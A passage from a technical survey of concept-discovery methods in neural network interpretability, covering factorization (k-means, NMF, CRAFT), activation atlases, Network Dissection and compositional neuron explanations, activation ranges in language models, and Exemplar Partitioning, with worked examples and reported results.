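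One ACE experiment suggests that the network can still recognize segments cut out of their original images. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. These rates are far above chance, but a collage can get the right label without producing the activations that a real photograph would.

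### A common formula

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that ACE's clustering and its main alternatives solve the same problem under different constraints. Let $A$ be a matrix with one row per patch and one column per unit. The aim is to find $k$ concept vectors, the rows of a matrix $V$, and a matrix $U$ of weights that minimise

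$$\lVert A - UV \rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $A$ and $UV$.

- In k-means, each row of $U$ has one nonzero entry, which equals 1. Each row of $UV$ is then the centroid of that patch's cluster, and the formula gives the k-means error $E$.
- In principal component analysis (PCA), the concept vectors are at right angles to each other, and weights may be negative.
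- In non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), no entry of $U$ or $V$ may be negative. This suits activations that come out of ReLU units, which are never negative. Concepts can only add to one another and never cancel out.

SAEs also fit the formula, with a limit on the number of nonzero weights.

Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to fur and another that responds to grass, and we want two concepts from three patches:

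| Patch | Activation | k-means replaces it with | NMF weights for fur and grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (10,0) | (8,2) | 1 and 0 |
| Fur and grass | (6,4) | (8,2) | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Grass | (0,10) | (0,10) | 0 and 1 |

K-means has to put the mixed patch in one cluster, and the error is lowest, at 16, if that cluster is fur. The fur centroid then moves to (8,2), so the fur concept includes a bit of grass, and the pure fur patch and the mixed patch become indistinguishable. NMF can use (10,0) and (0,10) as its concept vectors and rebuild all three patches exactly.

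We can turn the weights into regions by assigning each patch to the concept with the largest weight. *Segmentation by Factorization* (2024) does this to segment microscope images of tissue. In our example, the mixed patch would go to fur. However, the factorization doesn't fix the length of the concept vectors. If we double the fur vector to (20,0), the mixed patch's weights become 0.3 for fur and 0.4 for grass, so the patch goes to grass even though its reconstruction is the same. The vectors therefore need a common scale before their weights can be compared.

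The directions of the concept vectors can be ambiguous too. Suppose every patch is mixed, with activations (8,2), (5,5) and (2,8). The vectors (10,0) and (0,10) rebuild them exactly, but so do (8,2) and (2,8). The first patch is either four parts fur to one part grass, or a pure example of a single concept. Archetypal analysis would choose the second pair because it requires each concept vector to be an average of real activations, not because of anything in the network.

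Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that we can't tell from low reconstruction error which set of concepts is meaningful. They propose checking whether a few of the discovered vectors, combined with non-negative weights, can rebuild directions learned from human labels. This tests whether expected concepts are present but can't validate a concept that has no labels.

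### Deep Feature Factorization and CRAFT

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) predates ACE and avoids its problem with segments. The method runs whole images through the network, stacks the vectors from every position of every feature map into $A$, and applies NMF. Each column of $U$ corresponds to a concept and gives one heat map per image, showing where that concept appears.

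In pictures of a gymnast, a single concept covered most of her body. Using two concepts separated her midsection from her limbs, using three separated her arms from her legs, and adding a fourth picked out the beam. The method found parts of the Taj Mahal from only five photographs, although the network had never learned a class for it.

Collins and colleagues also measured how well a single concept covers the main object in a set of pictures. The table compares the concept's IoU, in percent, with that of the best of three earlier segmentation methods. Two of those methods have no score for the pyramids or the gymnast. The refinement uses the original image to sharpen the coarse heat maps.

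| Picture set | One concept | With refinement | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 91 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 57 |
| Gymnast | 43 | 52 | 94 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 94 |

This method is mediocre at outlining whole objects, partly because the single concept doesn't have to be the object. Collins and colleagues note that it may be the background.

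CRAFT uses NMF on rectangular crops instead. Many modern networks train on crops, so a resized crop is closer to their training data than a segment on a grey background. For a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each crop's feature map into one vector before applying NMF. It selects images by the network's predicted class rather than their true label, so that the concepts can also explain the network's mistakes.

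If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest weight for it and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer. A late layer may have merged concepts that were still distinct earlier.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network. If $M_i$ is the multiplier for concept $i$, $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others, and $Y$ is the output, the total Sobol index is

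$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} .$$

The index gives the share of the output's variance that would remain on average if we fixed every multiplier except $M_i$. Unlike TCAV, it involves large changes and accounts for their size. But the network receives $UV$ rather than $A$, so the index misses the effect of anything the factorization left out.

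Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. A score of 1 means that people who saw explanations did as well as people who saw none.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best heat-map method without concepts | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

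The version of CRAFT without heat maps is the fairest comparison with ACE, and it did better than ACE on all three tasks. We can't attribute this to the crops alone, because CRAFT also changes the factorization and the importance score. On the fox task, people who saw concept explanations did worse than people who saw none.

In CRAFT's odd-one-out test, with five crops from the same class, machine-learning experts found the odd crop 70% of the time and non-experts 61%. For concepts from the recursive step, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, but only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant. ACE's 99% came from a different test with trimmed clusters, so the higher score doesn't show that ACE's concepts are more coherent.

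### Which factorization is best?

The 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF on ten ImageNet classes without human judges. The table gives the results for the final layer of a ResNet50. Instability measures how much the concept vectors change when the images change, and the last column measures how far the reconstructions lie from real activations.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Weights equal to zero | Instability | Distance from real activations |
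|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise. This is reasonable if patches often contain several concepts, but k-means was clearly more stable in all three networks they tested. A researcher who wants to get the same regions from a new sample of images has a good reason to prefer k-means.

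*Clustering for Explainability* (Lambert, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared four algorithms for clustering the channels of single images. K-means had the best silhouette score, at 0.64, while Gaussian mixtures scored −0.03. The silhouette score rewards compact, well-separated clusters, and k-means explicitly optimises for compactness, so its high score is weak evidence that its clusters are meaningful.

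Fel and colleagues also grouped images by the concept that contributed most to the network's decision. Images in the same group need not have similar activations. Peel texture was the main concept in 90% of lemon images, and an orange with similar peel was misclassified as a lemon. When the main concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

### The activation atlas

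The activation atlas, from 2019, gives an overview of a whole layer instead of a list of concepts for one class. To build it, researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and took the activation at one random position in each. They then used an algorithm such as t-SNE to lay these activations out on a plane, with similar ones close together where possible. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the original activations in each cell, and generated an image that would roughly reproduce each average.

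The result looks like a map, with animal heads in one area, fur and legs in another, and sand that gradually turns into water. In a middle layer, sand and water are separate, while a later layer has cells that combine them into something like a sandbar.

A plane can't preserve all the distances. In a space with 512 dimensions, 513 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. Algorithms like t-SNE distort the long distances to preserve the short ones, so the gaps between distant areas of the map mean little. Activations that share a cell may also be far apart in the original space, in which case the cell's picture is a blend that may not correspond to anything the network computes. The creators warn that a smooth path across the map, for example from one fruit to many, may not be smooth in activation space.

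The atlas also depends on the chosen photographs, and its creators found that atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare. Still, researchers can use it to form hypotheses to test. One cell that supported "great white shark" resembled the red stitching on a baseball, and pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark". Across ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 images, the classification switched to the intended class for about two in five images. The creators had picked promising examples, so this isn't the success rate of a typical cell.

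### Grouping whole-layer patterns

One can also group entire images by the state of a whole layer. *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) does this with relaxed decision regions, which record only whether each unit is on or off. The distance between two images is the number of units whose states differ.

To build a region around a target image, the method takes the target and its nearest neighbours by this distance, usually 5 to 10 images in total. From the units that have the same state in all of these images, it picks the 9 to 15 whose states are rarest in the rest of the data. For example, it would favour a unit that is on in all of these images but in only 10% of the others. The region contains every image that matches the target on the chosen units. Regions around different targets can overlap,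 so they don't form a partition.

Chang and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned only to tell cats from dogs, by checking whether the regions nevertheless grouped pets by breed. Purity here means the share of images in a region that have the target's breed:

| Grouping method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed decision region | 35.1% | 40.8% | 34.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, on-off distance | 30.3% | 32.8% | 32.9% |
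| Nearest neighbours, angle | 25.0% | 23.2% | 28.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, straight-line distance | 18.3% | 16.6% | 27.5% |

Much of the gain comes from the on-off distance rather than the selection of units. This is evidence against k-means' assumption that straight-line distance measures similarity well. However, even the best regions consist mostly of other breeds, and breed labels can't show whether people would see some other shared property in them.

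Neural Activation Patterns (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) averages each channel's activation over the image and clusters the resulting vectors with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and may leave points unclustered. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that HDBSCAN with the recommended settings left 73–95% of images unclustered in a ResNet-50. K-means would have assigned all of these images to regions, with no sign of a problem.

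Their refinement replaces each channel's average with an estimated distribution of the channel's values, and compares these distributions. This did not reduce the number of unclustered images under the original settings, but different HDBSCAN settings did.

They then applied both versions to a neural network that decodes radio signals. With settings that left few signals unclustered, nearly all the signals fell into one big cluster, and cluster quality scores were close to zero. A two-dimensional layout showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. Such a layout can be misleading, as with the atlas, but the poor cluster scores didn't depend on it. The result also makes physical sense, because conventional receivers adjust gradually to noise too.

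The receiver's concepts had no labels, so Tuononen and colleagues tested whether the clusters would reject signals unlike those in training. The original version accepted 745 of 4,790 unfamiliar signals, and the refined version accepted only 2. The refined version also accepted fewer familiar signals, 79% instead of 92%. Overall, it separated familiar from unfamiliar signals better, at least for the one type of unfamiliar signal in the test. However, a boundary around the training data can do this without dividing that data into concepts.

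## Dividing the range of a single neuron

The methods so far compare whole activations, which have hundreds of coordinates. A simpler partition uses only one. A researcher divides a single neuron's possible values into intervals and looks for what the inputs that produce values in each interval have in common. In the full activation space, each interval corresponds to a slab between two parallel flat surfaces. The other neurons can take any value within the slab, so two activations in it may be very far apart.

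### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, cut each neuron's range in two and interpreted only the upper part. For a neuron in an image network, the steps are:

1. Run a set of labelled images through the network and record the neuron's value at every position of the feature map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
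4. Compare the mask with the pixels that carry each label, and give the neuron the label that fits best.

The labels come from Broden, a dataset that covers nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. IoU again measures fit, here for sets of pixels rather than boxes. It is the shared area summed over all images, divided by the total area summed over all images.

The following example takes its masks from La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, but the labels are invented. It treats six pixels as the whole dataset:

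| | Pixels covered | Shared with neuron | Covered by either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's mask | 1, 2, 3 | | | |
| River | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Blue | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Water | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |

All three labels share two pixels with the mask, but "river" wins because it covers the fewest pixels outside it.

Real scores are much lower. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels can't score above 0.05 with a label that covers 10% of them, even if every pixel in the mask carries the label.

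"Network Dissection" tested whether single neurons match concepts better than other directions in activation space do. It rotated the activation space of a layer in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and treated the new axes as if they were neurons. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it. The result therefore supports studying the network's own axes rather than arbitrary ones.

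### From labels to formulas

A neuron may respond to something that no single label describes, so Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for logical formulas that combine labels. They explained one neuron in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

With 1,105 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to build a formula from three concepts. Mu and Andreas use beam search to avoid checking them all. The search starts with the ten best single labels, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

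Beam search can miss the best formula. Suppose we keep only one formula at each step of the six-pixel example. The search starts with "river" and moves to "river AND blue", which covers pixels 1 and 2 and scores 0.67. Adding a third concept doesn't improve the score. But "(water AND NOT blue) OR river" covers pixels 1 to 4 and scores 0.75. The search never reaches it, because "water AND NOT blue" scores only 0.33 on its own. La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given form, and found that when concepts overlap, 10–40% of beam search's explanations score lower than that formula.

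Allowing up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. An increase was expected because longer formulas have more ways to fit the mask, but some of these formulas also correct a misleading label. For example, Network Dissection labels one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.17 and includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, so the neuron seems to respond to sports fields in general.

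Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic. A neuron's formula alone isn't enough to tell which kind it is. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks like a random list, but from the images the neuron appeared to detect vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

A neuron that is easy to describe doesn't necessarily help the network make correct predictions. The scene classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated neurons with a high IoU (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and it was less accurate on inputs that activated such neurons (a correlation of −0.60). Many of its easily described neurons encode shortcuts. For example, one responds when "man" appears in the first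 sentence but not in the second, and makes the answer "contradiction" more likely.

### Five ranges per neuron

In the image experiments, both methods leave 99.5% of a neuron's values unexplained. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extend them to the rest of the range:

1. Collect the neuron's non-zero values over the whole dataset.
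2. Group them with k-means, with K = 5. On a line, each cluster is an interval.
3. Turn each interval into a mask of the pixels whose values lie inside it.
4. Search for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with each mask.

To reduce computation, the search first uses the sizes and outlines of a formula's parts to estimate the highest IoU the formula could have, then computes the exact IoU only for promising candidates. In a test on the top 0.5% of values, this reduced the average number of exact calculations per neuron from 39,656 to 129.

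The main experiments used the same kind of scene classifier as Mu and Andreas. In the table below, activation coverage is the share of pixels in the range that satisfy the formula, and detection accuracy is the share of pixels satisfying the formula that are in the range. The last column gives the share of neurons whose formula was a "default label", which we explain below.

| Range of values | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Default labels |
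|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, single label | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | |
| Top 0.5%, formula | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | |
| Cluster 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| Cluster 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Cluster 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| Cluster 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Cluster 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

The lowest range has the best scores, but they are misleading because a formula covering 54% of all pixels and a range covering 34% of them would get almost exactly these scores by chance.

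The formulas in the lowest range confirm the suspicion, as they are mostly lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recur across neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks, every range got formulas of this kind. They are the default labels that the search returns when a mask has no pattern. Default labels appear where values are close to zero, which are not always the lowest values. In a DenseNet161 layer without ReLU units, where values can be negative, default labels appeared in 95% of the middle ranges but only 5% of the lowest and highest.

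Activation coverage is a form of purity, with the formula as the label. It averages 22% for the highest range, so more than three quarters of the pixels there don't satisfy the formula. Some of those pixels may show a concept that has no label, and masks enlarged from a coarse feature map rarely fit an object's outline. Still, these figures give little reason to call even the highest range homogeneous in meaning.

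Higher ranges often have more specific formulas, a pattern that La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialization. For instance, the higher ranges of one neuron correspond to streets in increasingly specific contexts. Lower values also tend to surround the object that produces the high ones. This may be partly an artifact of enlarging the feature map, since interpolation puts intermediate values between high and low ones.

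Other neurons have formulas with nothing in common, such as one that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 neurons to be polysemantic across the full range, though they call this judgement subjective. Using five formulas also gives more chances to find a mismatch than using one.

Using more ranges didn't help much. With 10 or 15 clusters, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new, and scores fell slightly. The overall pattern held for AlexNet, VGG-16 and networks trained on ImageNet.

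La Rosa and colleagues tested whether the network uses all these ranges by masking the values in one range at a time and counting how many predictions changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. This is good evidence that values in all five ranges matter, but it doesn't show that the formulas describe what the network uses those values for. For example, the lowest range affects predictions but nearly always has a default label.

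*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) also concludes that the highest values are not enough to explain a neuron. They report that these values account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that lower values often come from very different inputs. The highest values mattered more in the masking experiment, where masking the top 0.5% alone changed 12.9% of predictions.

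### Labels from a segmentation model

All these explanations depend on which concepts people have labelled. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human labels with a segmentation model that can mark any concept the user names. The rest of the method, including the five ranges, stays the same.

On the scene classifier, the new labels worked about as well as human ones, with a mean IoU of 0.079 in the highest range, compared with 0.070 for human labels. They are more useful where no suitable human labels exist. Without the new labels, the alternative for a bird species classifier was to probe it with ordinary labelled scenes, which produced explanations such as "pool table" for neurons trained only on birds.

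However, the choice between human and model labels matters most in the highest activation range, where the explanations are most specific. La Rosa and Gilpin found that the two kinds of labels led to the same concepts 86% of the time in the lowest range but only 56% in the highest. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same kind of object. Others come from errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

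In a study, 100 participants rated the open-vocabulary explanations of the bird network as much more relevant to its task than those from a segmentation model with a fixed list of concepts (4.30 against 2.59 out of 5). But they rated the open-vocabulary explanations lower for matching the marked areas (3.32 against 3.83). The fixed list often produced just "bird", which is hard to dispute but doesn't identify the species.

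### Different mixtures, same value

Giving each interval its own explanation assumes that each interval has one meaning. A formula with OR relaxes this assumption slightly, but it doesn't identify which of its concepts produced a particular value.

Superposition breaks the assumption because each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.6 times the strength of "dog" plus 0.3 times the strength of "car". The value is 6 for a dog of strength 10, a car of strength 20, or a dog of strength 5 with a car of strength 10. No division of the neuron's range, however fine, can separate these three cases. A second neuron with the two weights swapped would have the values 3, 12 and 7.5, so the information is present in the layer but not in the first neuron alone.

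Oikarinen and Weng propose explaining a neuron as a linear combination of concepts, which suits this example exactly. Such an explanation predicts the neuron's value from the concepts in the input, but it can't be used to infer from a value of 6 whether the input contains a dog or a car.

### Ranges in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, start from the concepts instead of the intervals. They take texts with known labels, such as news stories about sport or business, and record each neuron's values for each label. (A neuron here is one coordinate of the model's hidden state, usually in the second-to-last layer.) If the values for a concept have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the concept's range is

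$$[\,\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma\,] .$$

This range includes nearly 99% of the values in a bell-shaped distribution, and the measured distributions were close to bell-shaped. The ranges of different concepts may overlap, so they don't form a partition.

To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one concept while leaving the others intact. They selected the 30–50% of neurons with the largest average values for the target concept. They then set these neurons to zero either always or only when their values fell in the target's range. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

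| Model and dataset | Target, always | Target, in range | Other concepts, always | Other concepts, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

The range method removes the target concept almost as thoroughly and damages other concepts less. It also harmed Llama's general ability to predict text much less. But these results could occur even if each range doesn't have a single meaning. The target's range is chosen to contain nearly all of the target's values, so other concepts are damaged less whenever some of their values fall outside it.

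The ranges are also wide. If two concepts have bell-shaped distributions with the same $\sigma$ and means $2\sigma$ apart, the first concept's range contains 69% of the second concept's values.

In their abstract, Haider and colleagues call the overlap between concepts minimal, but the overlap they measured varies a lot between models and datasets. For BERT on encyclopedia topics, 86% of the pairwise comparisons showed less than 25% overlap. For Llama on a dataset of emotions, only 4% did, and 42% showed more than 75% overlap. Llama's results suggest that the range method helps less when concepts overlap more. As the share of comparisons with more than 75% overlap rose from 24% for encyclopedia topics to 28% for news and 42% for emotions, the accuracy that the range method saved on other concepts fell from 25 points to 18 and then to 10.

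## Covering a language model's activations with cells around stored examples

Mixtures of concepts that produce the same value in one neuron often differ in the full activation vector, so researchers have also clustered the full vectors that language models compute for words.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) did this for BERT, an older language model that computes a vector for each word from the whole sentence around it. They took about 210,000 words from news sentences, leaving out grammatical words such as "the" and words that were very rare or very common. They then grouped the final-layer vectors into 1,000 clusters by agglomerative (hierarchical) clustering, at each step merging the two clusters whose merger raised the k-means error $E$ the least.

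Three annotators looked at 279 of the clusters and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. The standard was lenient, since a cluster counted as meaningful if its words shared any linguistic property, even a suffix or a capital letter. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and the cluster closest to it contained decimal numbers used for sums of money. Another contained "Moms" and "Granny" along with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", a grouping that Dalvi and colleagues attribute to associations in BERT's training text.

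Agglomerative clustering needs the distance between every pair of vectors, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. Dalvi and colleagues put it at about 400 GB for 200,000 vectors. Several papers still used the method. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) applies it to models after further training on a task, and *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) explains predictions using the clusters, such as those for different facets of the word "trump".

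Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) found in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* that k-means gives concepts of similar quality with much less computation. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) replaces clustering with a learned list of representative vectors. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) compares k-means with a version of agglomerative clustering that takes a distance threshold instead of a number of clusters, so the number of clusters depends on the data.

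With all of these methods, a cluster may contain only uses of a single word. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that in early and middle layers, a noun's nearest neighbours are almost all other occurrences of the same noun. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping any word that occurred more than ten times.

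### Exemplar Partitioning

Exemplar Partitioning (EP), which Rumbelow published in May 2026 and has since revised, also uses a distance threshold, but it never needs to hold all the activations in memory. It is a form of leader clustering, an algorithm from the 1970s that Hawasly and colleagues had also tried on language models. Each region is built around an exemplar, a real activation that the method stores together with the text that produced it. The steps are:

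1. Run the model on a sample of text and use the activations to compute a centre, $\mu$.
2. Subtract the centre from every activation and scale the result to length one.
3. Measure the distances between pairs of activations in the sample, and set the threshold $\theta$ at the $p$-th percentile of these distances.
4. Go through a stream of new activations. If an activation lies within $\theta$ of its nearest exemplar, it joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region.
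5. Stop when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, has produced no new exemplar.

The researcher chooses $p$, and a smaller $p$ gives smaller and more numerous regions. To find the centre, the method averages the directions of the sampled activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and then moves out along this average direction $u$ as far as the activations extend on average:

$$u = \frac{\sum_i a_i/\lVert a_i\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_i a_i/\lVert a_i\rVert \big\rVert}, \qquad \mu = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i\cdot u\Big)\,u .$$

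Centring and scaling turn an activation $a$ into

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a-\mu}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert},$$

and the distance between $a$ and $b$ is the cosine distance $1-\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)$. It is 0 if the two lie in the same direction from the centre, 1 if their directions are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite.

With only two dimensions, every scaled activation is a point on a circle, and we can describe it by an angle. Take five activations A to E at 0°, 25°, 40°, 100° and 120°. They form ten pairs, of which three are less than 30° apart, so a threshold of 30° (a cosine distance of 0.13) corresponds to a $p$ of roughly 30. If the activations arrive in alphabetical order, the algorithm runs as follows:

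| Activation | Angle | Nearest exemplar so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | none | becomes an exemplar |
| B | 25° | A, 25° away | joins A |
| C | 40° | A, 40° away | becomes an exemplar |
| D | 100° | C, 60° away | becomes an exemplar |
| E | 120° | D, 20° away | joins D |

The result is three regions. B joined A's region before C existed, but B is only 15° from C. After construction, the method assigns every activation to its nearest exemplar, as in any Voronoi partition, so B would fall in C's region.

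If B arrives first instead, A and C both join it, because they are 25° and 15° from B. D and E again form their own region, so the same five activations give two regions instead of three.

### What the distance leaves out

The centring step matters because the activations in a residual stream share a large common offset. For example, the activations (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0.998 when measured from the origin. When measured from their centre, (100, 0), they point in opposite directions and their similarity is −1. Without centring, almost any two activations would look alike, and a percentile of their distances would mostly reflect tiny differences in angle.

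Part of the problem comes from a few dimensions with outsized values, like the constant channels in DINOv3. Centring fixes this only if those values are constant. If the first coordinate in our example varies between 90 and 110, the mean of the four activations (110, 3), (110, −3), (90, 3) and (90, −3) is still (100, 0). After centring, (110, 3) has a similarity of 0.83 with (110, −3) and −0.83 with (90, 3). The clustering would therefore group them by the first coordinate, whatever the second one represents.

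Scaling to length one also discards information. Two activations in the same direction from the centre count as identical even if one is fifty times as far out, so the regions can't represent a feature that depends on magnitude. Rumbelow justifies the scaling with the common assumption that features are directions, and leaves the comparison with other distances to future work. The threshold is also the same for every region and in every direction, whereas each of Shafran and colleagues' Gaussian regions has its own shape.

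### Why the exemplars don't move

A streaming method could let its centres move, as k-means does, by keeping a running mean for each region and measuring the distance from each new activation to that mean. Rumbelow tried this and found that it often produced regions that took in most of the stream as their means approached the mean of all the data.

It isn't hard to see how this can happen. Suppose the threshold requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.126. A region has ten members, with a similarity of 0.2 between each pair. A new activation about something else has a similarity of 0.1 with each member, so no single member used as an exemplar would accept it. But the members' individual peculiarities partly cancel in their mean, which leaves more of what they have in common. The similarity between the new activation and the normalised mean is

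$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{9}{10}\times 0.2}} \approx 0.19 ,$$

so the region accepts it. The mean then shifts a little towards the general run of activations, which makes the next unrelated activation easier to accept, and that activation never gets to found a region of its own. In k-means there is less danger of this, since the number of centres is fixed and they compete for every point.

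A fixed exemplar avoids this drift. EP stores the mean of each region's members for later, but does not use it to decide which activations join a region during construction.

Along with the mean, the method stores the coherence of each region. If $C_i$ is the set of members of region $i$, then

$$c_i = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{a\in C_i}\phi(a)\big\rVert}{|C_i|} .$$

For A, B and C in the example above, coherence is 0.96. The squared error of the scaled members around their plain average equals $|C_i|(1-c_i^2)$, so it falls as coherence rises.

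### How many regions, and how wide

Rumbelow points out that the number of regions in EP depends on the data, unlike the size of an SAE's list. It depends just as much on $p$, so the researcher still chooses the number indirectly. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, $p = 10$ gave 203 regions, $p = 4$ gave 1,193, and $p = 1$ gave 20,295. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection.

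At coarse settings the regions are extremely wide. According to an earlier version of the paper, the threshold for the 203 regions was a cosine distance of 0.874, so an activation could join an exemplar whose direction was 83° from its own. The members of a region still have something in common, because two random directions in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. But for a member at the threshold, the exemplar's direction accounts for only 1.6% of its squared length (0.126 squared), so the exemplar is far from representing the whole region.

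The members of a region don't always have similar meanings either. One region at $p = 8$ contained "began", "started" and "begun", but also the code identifier "ArgsConstructor". Other regions seemed to group tokens by their role in the text instead of their content. To label a region, Rumbelow often used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to an intermediate vector and lists the tokens that this vector makes most likely. The few tokens listed for the exemplar may not describe the region's other members.

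In an experiment with colours, the resolution changed what the regions captured. Rumbelow built 300 prompts of the form "40 (blue) red" from three colours and recorded the activation at the last token of each. She used the adjusted Rand index to compare the regions with two sets of labels, the final colour and the ordered pair of colours. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance.

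| Regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

With three regions, the partition matches the final colour exactly, and with seven it nearly matches the six colour pairs. With 29 it matches neither, because it also splits prompts that have the same two colours. No single resolution suits both groupings, and Rumbelow could recognise the resolutions that matched here only because she already knew the labels.

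The stopping rule also affects the number of regions. If a kind of activation occurs once in 16,384 tokens on average, there is about a 37% chance that a batch contains none, so construction may stop before any appears. Rumbelow didn't tune the batch length. In an earlier experiment with one shared threshold, layer 20 needed 89 regions for chat text and 42 for computer code, but these counts may depend on the stopping rule as well as the text.

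The cells cover the whole space, so even an activation unlike anything in the stream gets a region. Its distance to the nearest exemplar gives some indication that it is unusual. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, activations from random tokens were 0.04 to 0.08 further from their nearest exemplar than those from the Pile. The difference was smaller in layer 20 than in layer 4. Distances for activations from Bulgarian Wikipedia, which is unlike most of the Pile, were generally in between.

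### What changes with the order of the data

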